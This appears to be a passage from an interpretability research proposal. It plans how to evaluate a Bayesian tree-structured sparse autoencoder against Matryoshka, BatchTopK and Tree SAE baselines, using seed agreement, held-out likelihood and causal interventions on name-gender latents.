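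Agreement between seeds is also worth reporting as a separate result. One could match latents across runs, as Song and colleagues did, and then count how often two latents have the same parent-child relation in two runs with independent seeds.

Held-out log likelihood requires more care because an ordinary SAE doesn't define a probability for its data. The cleanest comparison holds one trained SAE fixed and scores two models of its switches, one that gives each latent its own frequency and one that uses the tree. To compare different SAEs, we would need to give each a noise level and a prior on strengths, then estimate the probability of the activations by sampling. In either case, the test set should consist of whole documents, because a test token could be much easier to predict if its neighbours were in the training set.

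The last test is whether the network uses the parent, since Sakata and colleagues found that a parent can be easy to read from activations even when changing it rarely affects the output. On sentences about Lily, one could replace the direction for "female name" with the one for "male name" and leave the "Lily" latent unchanged. If the tree is right, the network should become more likely to continue with "he" but should still repeat the name as "Lily". Removing only the "Lily" latent should make the name less likely and leave "she" about as likely as before. Random directions of the same size and parents from other branches would serve as controls.

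### What would count against the Bayesian method?

The baselines should include a BatchTopK SAE, a Matryoshka SAE with tuned prefix lengths and weights, the Tree SAE, and the two-level SAE from *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*. Two further versions of the tree loss would show which part of it helps. One has a flat tree, and the other has a learned tree but applies the same penalty to every active latent.

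The clearest negative result would be a Tree SAE that finds as many planted links as the Bayesian method, including those with strong children, and does equally well in the interventions. The learned probabilities would then add complexity without a benefit. The same would be true if using the same penalty for every latent worked as well as using conditional probabilities.

It would also count against the method if $\sigma$, $m_k$ and $\tau_k$ had to be hand-tuned again for every layer, since that is no less arbitrary than choosing prefix lengths. If the method succeeds on planted trees but does worse than a Matryoshka SAE on Gemma, that would suggest the model's features don't form a tree.
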